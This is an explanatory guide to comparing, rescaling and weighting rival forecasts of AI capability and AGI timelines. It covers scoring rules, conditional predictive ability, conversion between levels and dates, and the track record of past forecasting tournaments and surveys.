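# How to combine rival AI capability and timeline forecasts when their accuracy depends on conditions

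## Rival AI forecasts and accuracy that depends on conditions

An AI forecast is a numerical estimate of how capable artificial intelligence will be at a given date, or of when it will reach a given level of ability. Governments, companies and funders plan around these forecasts, which differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the forecasting platform Metaculus in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by human researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), on a less demanding definition, was about 2033 in early 2026.

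Newer forecasts have widened the spread. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concluded from data from inside OpenAI and Google that forecasts of this type badly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. Forecasts differ partly because people are dating different things, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with the same definitions and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

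An analyst who needs one answer from rival AI forecasts can pick one, average them, or, more ambitiously, rely on different forecasters in different conditions. The third approach assumes that each forecaster is accurate at some times and poor at others. Econometricians have worked on it for decades, using economic series that produce a new outcome every month or quarter. AI forecasts have few outcomes to be checked against so far, so most of the method is borrowed from economics, and nobody has shown how well it transfers.

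### How each kind of source reaches a number

A source here means any person, panel, platform or model that issues forecasts and can receive a weight. Five kinds matter most for AI.

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. The best-known example uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Sarma and colleagues put the time horizon's doubling time at about seven months over 2019 to 2025, with signs of acceleration in the later data. Extending the curve is quick, but the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau that would bend it.

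A compute-based model projects how much computing power developers will be able to afford and estimates when that amount will match an anchor, such as an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median near 2050. Analysts who later used newer trends in similar models got central dates around 2030. Such models have the advantage of making their assumptions explicit, but Sarma and colleagues warn that a modest change in the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades.

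An expert panel asks specialists for probabilities or dates and usually reports the median. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) draws on more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel reports monthly. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round, on AI's effect on AI research.

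Superforecasters are people who have forecast earlier, mostly geopolitical, questions exceptionally well. Their forecasts are considered judgements rather than the output of a model. LEAP has 60 superforecasters. Some finished in the top two per cent of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, and the rest hold a certificate from the company Good Judgment.

A forecasting platform aggregates predictions from anyone who signs up. Metaculus, for example, uses a median that gives recent predictions more weight. In a prediction market, by contrast, participants buy and sell shares, and the price serves as the probability.

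Company leaders and AI systems also issue forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says specialised AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on standard questions, but treats their skill on less standard questions as unsettled. The kinds of forecast also overlap, so two that agree may rest on the same evidence. For example, superforecasters sit on the expert panel, and Lifland and colleagues revised their dates after METR published a new estimate of the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

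### What the forecast is of, and when someone made it

A capability forecast predicts the level of a measure of AI ability on a given date, while a timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level or milestone. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 one source makes a capability forecast that the time horizon will be 64 hours on 1 January 2028, and another makes a timeline forecast that it will reach 64 hours in June 2028 (the figures are invented). Both forecasts concern the same curve, but the analyst will measure the first forecast's error in hours and the second's in months.

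A timeline forecast needs to define its milestone as carefully as its date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

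In the example, the forecast origin is 1 January 2027, the date on which someone makes the forecast and so the latest date whose information it may use. The lead time is the interval from the origin to the date being forecast, which is twelve months for the capability forecast. (Econometricians call this the forecast horizon, but in AI "horizon" now usually refers to METR's measure.) Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, assume throughout that two methods forecast the same future value from the same origin.

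A mismatch in lead time or forecast period gives one forecast an advantage over its rival. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) compares economic forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead. The shorter lead time had the smaller loss in every comparison, as expected, since those forecasters had seen more data. Some periods are also harder to forecast than others, which is why *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018), on a family of macroeconomic models, calls a common forecast period essential.

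Published scores can hide how accuracy varies with the date of a forecast. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus by default averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, so the result combines predictions made on many dates. Its "spot" scores use only the prediction standing at one specified time, which makes them the right scores to compare with a survey or model run from the same date.

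### Scoring a forecast

A loss is the number that scores a forecast against the outcome, and lower is better. For quantities the usual choice is squared error, which Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, write as the square of the outcome minus the forecast. On the raw scale this works poorly for anything that grows by doubling, because the latest and largest values swamp all the others. The remedy used here is to apply the same formula to logarithms, with *y* for the outcome and *f* for the forecast:

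loss = (log₂ *y* − log₂ *f*)²

If the forecast is 8 hours and the outcome 16, the loss is (4 − 3)² = 1. A forecast of 32 hours would also have scored 1, since it misses by one doubling in the other direction. On the raw scale the two misses would have cost 64 and 256. (Logarithms to another base multiply every loss by the same constant, so the ranking of sources stays put.)

The Brier score of a forecast that gives an event probability *p* is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

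The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. As a loss it carries a minus sign, so a forecast of 0.7 scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. Metaculus reports the score without the minus sign, so higher is better, and an analyst has to flip the sign before treating it as a loss.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus gives an example of a rule that is not proper, which awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who reports the true probability of about 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, while one who reports 5% earns 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the 17% forecast does better on average.

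Proper scores can still rank sources differently, mostly because they penalize overconfidence differently. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves its logarithmic score by only 0.009 if it is right and worsens it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The Brier score of the wrong forecast barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998. A source with one confident blunder can therefore rank well on the Brier score and badly on the logarithmic score, so an analyst who chooses the score after seeing the results can choose which source ranks higher.

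The loss difference is one source's loss minus another's on the same question. If the outcome is 16 hours, source A's forecast of 8 has a loss of 1 and source B's forecast of 4 has a loss of 4. The difference, A minus B, is −3, which means A did better. A single difference is mostly luck, so the rest of the method relies on long runs of them, which AI forecasting doesn't have.

### Average and conditional accuracy

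The obvious thing to do with a run of loss differences is to average it. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, objected that this answers a question about the past, when a forecaster needs to know which method will do better next time. Two sources are equally accurate on average if the expected loss difference is zero:

E[ΔL] = 0

They have equal conditional predictive ability if it is zero given everything known at the forecast origin *t*, which econometricians write as the information set *F*ₜ:

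E[ΔL | *F*ₜ] = 0

The second statement is much stronger. It means that nobody, using what they know today, can tell which source will turn out more accurate.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Call a variable a condition if its value is known at the forecast origin and it may predict which source will do better, and call a range of its values a regime if the sources' relative accuracy is roughly stable within it. Let there be two regimes, equally common, with these expected squared errors:

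| | Source A | Source B | Loss difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Regime 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both sources have an average loss of 2, so an analyst who looked only at the bottom row would have no reason to prefer either. An analyst who always knew the regime and picked the better source for it would have an average loss of 1.

The relative accuracy of economic forecasters can also change with conditions. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US output growth with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were roughly on target before the recession of 2007–09. During the recession, the survey underestimated the severity of the slump by more than central banks did. Afterwards, central banks overestimated the recovery by more than the survey did. This reversal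 comes from a single crisis, so it doesn't establish a rule. Rossi advises measuring accuracy over shorter periods, because the overall average hides changes. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, likewise warns that comparisons which assume constant relative performance can give spurious results.

### Selecting, combining, and three questions in order

Selecting means using only one source. Combining with fixed weights means giving A weight *w* and B weight 1 − *w* on every occasion, and with equal weights *w* is one half. Combining with conditional weights lets *w* change with the condition. Suppose A forecasts a time horizon of 8 hours and B forecasts 32 (also invented numbers). Selecting A gives 8 hours. If the forecasts are averaged on the log scale, equal weights give 16 hours. A conditional rule might put three quarters of the weight on A in regime 1, which gives about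 11 hours, and three quarters on B in regime 2, which gives about 23.

Picking the better source in each regime is the extreme case of combining forecasts, with weights of one and zero. The 2006 journal version of Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* proposes a roughly similar two-step rule, which uses current information to select a forecast for the date of interest. In practice, people often combine forecasts without writing down the weights. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of AGI forecasters, finds none especially reliable, and puts "some weight on all the groups".

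Before reaching for conditional weights, an analyst has three questions to answer.

1. Do the sources differ in accuracy?
2. Can the analyst predict the difference in advance?
3. Does using the prediction gain more than estimating it costs?

For recent AI progress, the answer to the first question appears to be yes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Equal average accuracy would not have ruled out differences under particular conditions, since the sources in the table tie on average but differ in both regimes. Exact equality on every occasion would be a strange coincidence, so the size of the difference is what matters.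 Zhu and Timmermann prove that, under squared error, two different forecasts have the same conditional expected loss only if the expected outcome lies exactly midway between them.

A large difference in accuracy does not by itself justify conditional weights. If A beats B by the same margin in all circumstances, a fixed weight in A's favour is enough. Todd's 18 months were a period of fast progress, which favours whoever expected fast progress, so they cannot show how the same groups would rank in a slow one. Even if extrapolation wins while trends hold and loses when they break, the analyst learns only at the end whether the trend held. Unless some variable visible at the forecast origin signals a break, the table's score of 1 requires knowledge that nobody has when making the forecast.

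Practitioners tend to skip the third question. The analyst has to estimate each source's accuracy in each regime from past outcomes. Ten resolved questions split between two equally common regimes leave about five for each estimate, so one freak result can reverse the apparent ranking. The possible gain may also be smaller than the table suggests, because its fall from 2 to 1 is a gain over picking a single source. The score of a plain average of A and B depends on how correlated their errors are, which the table doesn't show. Equal weights need no estimation, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be superior given enough data, which AI forecasting is a long way from having.

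## Putting rival forecasts on a common scale

Even a simple average is meaningful only if the forecasts are for the same event. Lifland and colleagues expect their milestone in 2027, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050 for a different one. The midpoint, about 2038, doesn't correspond to any defined event. Before weighting the forecasts, the analyst therefore checks that they share an event, a rule for deciding whether it has happened, a forecast origin, and a set of assumptions about the world.

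### What each source is dating

The table gives the latest statements from the main sources. The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR's figures are second-hand. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information on the headline numbers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general AI ability. The table uses the ECI level and growth rate that the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecast, put into its own model in August 2026.

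| Source | Forecast origin | Statement | Event or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Median 2047 | Same |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI, given no substantial deliberate slowdown |
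| Metaculus | Early 2026 | Median about 2033 | AGI, on a less demanding definition than the AI Impacts survey's |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| METR trend, via Faisal | November 2026 | About a work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months | Time horizon on METR's newest tasks |
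| ECI trend, via AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 161, rising about 15 points a year | Index score |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI has to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It also has to cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. An AI company could replace its researchers with software years before anything met that standard in law or accountancy. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone closer to the panel's AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

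Small changes in wording can matter as much as large ones. AI Impacts also asked its survey respondents when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In each of the three years AI Impacts ran the survey, the 50% date for this event was more than 60 years later than for the event in the table, though the two sound nearly the same.

Even when an analyst can't match two definitions, one forecast can sometimes set a bound on the other. If AI can't reach a harder milestone without passing an easier one, the easier one must be at least as likely to have happened by any given date. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would meet nearly all of the panel's standard. Yet the 2023 survey's forecast for this harder event was 2047, while the panel's forecast for the easier one was 2050. Different definitions can't explain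 why the harder event has the earlier date. The gap reflects real disagreement, plus whatever delay the panelists expect before such a system goes on sale and most of them accept that it counts.

Some forecasters do disagree about the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely. This is mostly a disagreement about what will happen, though part of the gap may arise because Lifland and colleagues assume no slowdown and Zvi doesn't explicitly do so.

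Two figures can also share a unit but measure different things. Naam estimates the length of task that AI completes at 80% success on METR's scale, and finds it 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Whatever the cause, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about 20 months at one doubling every four months.

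### Who decides, and when the forecast dates from

The panel's AGI question is settled once more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so they are forecasting the group's future opinion as well as technological progress. A footnote in the same publication describes AGI differently, as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so the analyst should keep the exact wording that the panelists answered.

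An earlier question to the same panel shows how a resolution rule can change what a number means. It asked what share of the panel in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, and the institute first reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected its wording, including in *Introducing LEAP*, to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", and maintained that its main findings stood. An expected share of 23% could mean that everyone is confident that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", or that there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The chance of a majority for "rapid" is close to zero in the first case and 23% in the second.

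The date of a forecast matters because people revise their forecasts quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Lifland and colleagues' forecast, gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Compared with a panel surveyed in April and May, the November forecast had the benefit of half a year of extra news.

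The remedy is to choose one origin date and use the last forecast that each source had published by then. With an origin of 15 May 2026, the panel's survey would be compared with the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In that update, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The two forecasts would then share an origin but still predict different events. The 2023 survey should be compared with other forecasts from 2023.

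### From a level to a date

Trend extrapolations usually give a level, and panels usually give a date. One identity connects them:

P(date ≤ *t*) = P(level at *t* ≥ threshold)

If the measure never falls, the chance that AI reaches a threshold by time *t* equals the chance that the measure is at or above the threshold at time *t*. If a score could pass the threshold in March and drop back below it by June, the chance of being at or above the threshold in June would understate the chance of having reached it by then. The best result by any model so far can't fall unless someone revises the measure, so the analyst should convert that record rather than the scores of individual products.

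Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon is 12 hours and the milestone is a work month of 167 hours. Reaching the milestone takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling and 27 months at seven.

The doubling time is uncertain, so the analyst gives it a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed) with a median of 4 months and a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. AI reaches the work month within 24 months if the doubling time is at most 24/3.8 = 6.3 months. Since ln(6.3/4) is about 0.46, that cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of arrival within 24 months is about 94%. The same calculation gives a 22% chance of arrival within 12 months.

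The 94% figure depends heavily on the standard deviation of 0.3. That value leaves only a 3% chance that the doubling time is seven months or more, even though it averaged seven months from 2019 to 2025. Raising the standard deviation to 0.6 lowers the chance within 24 months to 78%.

A constant doubling time is also an assumption, and METR's study of Anthropic gives a reason to doubt it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If, for illustration, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 15 months in the example would shrink to about 13.

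Choosing the threshold can be harder than projecting the trend. The AI Futures Project doesn't know what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Its preferred method therefore uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, increases the time needed from 21 months to 44.

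The group's three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they admit that wanting to confirm their existing views may have influenced their choices.

Conversion can also check a single source for consistency. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for both a level and a date. The median expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. The median expert also expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, only 1.2 doublings later. The two answers imply that the doubling time jumps to somewhere between two and a half and just over three years. The experts may have expected an abrupt slowdown, or people may reason differently about levels and dates.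 The two medians also need not come from the same person. An analyst who converts the level to a date by assuming a steady doubling time gets a much earlier date than the panel gave.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that connects the last two rows of the table. Among the models METR measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Growth of 15 points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months. This is close to METR's trend, but it doesn't independently confirm that trend, because the rule comes from METR's measurements.

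### Removing hidden conditions

The panel's median of 2050 applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Similarly, the panel's quartiles of 2039 and 2065 correspond to unconditional chances of roughly 20% and 60%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057, seven years later than the panel's conditional median.

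Multiplying two medians only approximates the median of the panelists' own products, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have it on the other. For example, three hypothetical panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 60% and 90%, and the chance of arrival by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. The panelists' own products are 24%, 30% and 63%, with a median of 30%. An analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

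Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated its forecasts as conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude slowdowns caused by, for example, government intervention. The group's earlier supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its older and newer forecasts may therefore differ in their assumptions as well as their predictions.

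To make a no-slowdown forecast unconditional, the analyst also needs the probability of a slowdown and the probability that the capability arrives despite one. Suppose, with invented numbers, a source gives a 60% chance of arrival by some date if there is no slowdown, and the analyst estimates a 25% chance of a slowdown and a 10% chance of arrival by that date if one happens. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 48%. The analyst could instead convert every forecast to the no-slowdown condition, but would then have to adjust all those that already allow for a slowdown.

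Raw model output is also conditional on the model being right. The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's results and each forecaster's overall judgement, which can differ widely. Its previous model put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in December 2028, while Eli Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown flaws in the model. For similar reasons, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the current model's 70% to 60%. An analyst can use either the model's results or the forecaster's judgement, as long as the record of past forecasts uses the same one throughout.

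### From a few quantiles to a full distribution

Most sources publish a median and perhaps two other points, but the analyst needs a probability for every year. In a review of long-range forecasts, the research organisation Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right-hand tail, to each set of known years and probabilities. It then read the missing values off the curve. The review also combined the forecasts, using subjective weights from Epoch AI's staff.

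The results should be read with care, as Epoch AI warned. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had put transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the last two points and ignored the first. The curve gave 24% by 2030 and had already passed 10% in 2024. That doesn't strictly contradict "more than 10%" by 2036, but few people who believed the curve would have described their 2036 forecast that way.

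The panel's quartiles, a fuller example, fall 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026. The curves fitted to them here are illustrative and were not published by the institute. A gamma distribution with shape 1.8 and scale 16.2 years gives 24%, 50% and 74% at those points, close to the target values of 25%, 50% and 75%. A lognormal with a median of 24 years and a log standard deviation of 0.81 gives 22%, 50% and 73%. The two curves differ more in the tails, where the panel published no figures. The gamma gives a 4% probability by 2030 and the lognormal about 1%, so a probability for 2030 depends more on the choice of curve than on the experts' forecasts. The curves also put 4% and 8% after 2100, although the condition rules out those dates. The analyst has to cut the curve off at 2100 and refit it to the quartiles before multiplying by 80%.

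A curve fitted to panel medians may also be too narrow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. If the published quartiles are medians of the individual quartiles, the fitted curve describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out the disagreement. Where only medians are available, the analyst should at least try a wider curve and check how much the answer changes.

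### Scoring on the right version of a measure

Measures of AI ability change after people have made forecasts about them. METR's fix of March 2026 cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Suppose a source forecast 10 hours in January for a model that came out at 10 hours on the old calculation and 8 on the new one (invented figures). The forecast was perfect on the old calculation, but its loss on the new one is (log₂ 8 − log₂ 10)² = 0.10, all because of the fix. A rival that forecast 8 hours in April, knowing about the fix, would appear to be the better forecaster.

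A correction to a calculation is easier to handle than a new set of tasks, because METR can apply either method to the same results. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. No fixed factor converts a percentage on the old problems into a percentage on the new ones, since a model may have gained on some and lost on others. The analyst must judge a forecast made for the old set by scores on that set, and should drop the question if nobody runs the newer models on it.

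METR's time horizon now has the same problem, because METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 40-hour work week on the new tasks is 1.7 doublings above the 12 hours in the example, but if the 12 hours came from the old tasks, an unknown part of that rise would come from the change of tasks. Going from a work week to a work month takes another 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the new doubling time of 3.6 months. That forecast applies only to the new tasks, and the analyst should record it under that version.

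## What scored AI forecasts show so far

Once rival forecasts share an event, an origin and a version of the measure, the analyst can score them and start to estimate weights. But few AI forecasts have resolved, and Sarma and colleagues list this shortage first among the field's weaknesses. Most existing scores come from one tournament, a handful of surveys, and forecasters who graded their own work.

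### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three were the best scores language models reached on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

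| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference in logarithmic loss (experts − superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | −0.83 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | −1.24 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | −0.77 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | −1.32 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | −1.04 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought the actual outcomes unlikely, the superforecasters much more so. The loss differences are calculated from the institute's percentages, treating each group as a single forecaster. All four differences favour the experts, who typically gave the outcomes about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes resulted from the same surge in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent outcomes would be.

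Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

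So in both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This is weak support for a rule of trusting experts on AI and superforecasters on climate, because each field has few outcomes and the AI experts and climate experts are different people. The rule also doesn't help an analyst whose questions are all about AI. That analyst would need some advance sign that AI progress was about to fall short of the experts' expectations, as carbon capture did.

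The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement several times larger than the gap in accuracy between the groups. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. The median didn't beat the trend algorithm either, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm.

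The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about extrapolation on AI benchmarks, where scores changed quickly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH. Accuracy on the resolved questions also had no clear relation to participants' views of long-run risk, so it is a limited guide to weighting long-range forecasts.

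### Earlier benchmark forecasts

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the platform Hypermind for June of each of the next four years. The forecast for the MATH benchmark in June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, scored the next round of forecasts along with his own, registered in July 2022. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus forecast from the same day did slightly better than his. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside its predicted range, even though its forecasters had an extra month of information. Steinhardt points out that this is a sample of two.

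He also compared the XPT groups before their questions had resolved, using newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the outcomes. Those forecasts implied a 50% chance that the 2024 score on MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. He therefore ranked the experts higher, and the tournament's results later supported this ranking. This method is useful when few outcomes are known, but it rewards agreement with Metaculus even when Metaculus is wrong.

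In a later Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best MATH score by 1 January 2025. The community's final forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but the question stayed open until the day it resolved. The final forecast therefore had almost no lead time, which makes the close match weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy. The spot score uses the forecast from 15 December 2021, three years earlier. A comparison with the XPT would need the community forecast from mid-2022.

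### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the median forecast in the AI Impacts survey was 2047.

Forecasters' median predictions were close on several benchmarks. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. Their predictions were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

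The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was nearly double that, at $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even if that had tripled, the upper end of the growth many respondents assumed, revenue would have reached only $19.2 billion.

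For FrontierMath, a difference of weeks in the forecast origin also changed the sign of the error. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The 25% isn't quite comparable with the eventual result, because it came from OpenAI's own evaluation and the result came from Epoch AI's, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

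Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, so the respondents' uncertainty was about right. On revenue, only 58% did.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. OpenAI scrapped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be scored.

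Respondents' AGI timelines were not clearly related to how well they predicted 2025. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored a little higher on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, but a difference that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the pace in each prediction. It estimates that, overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

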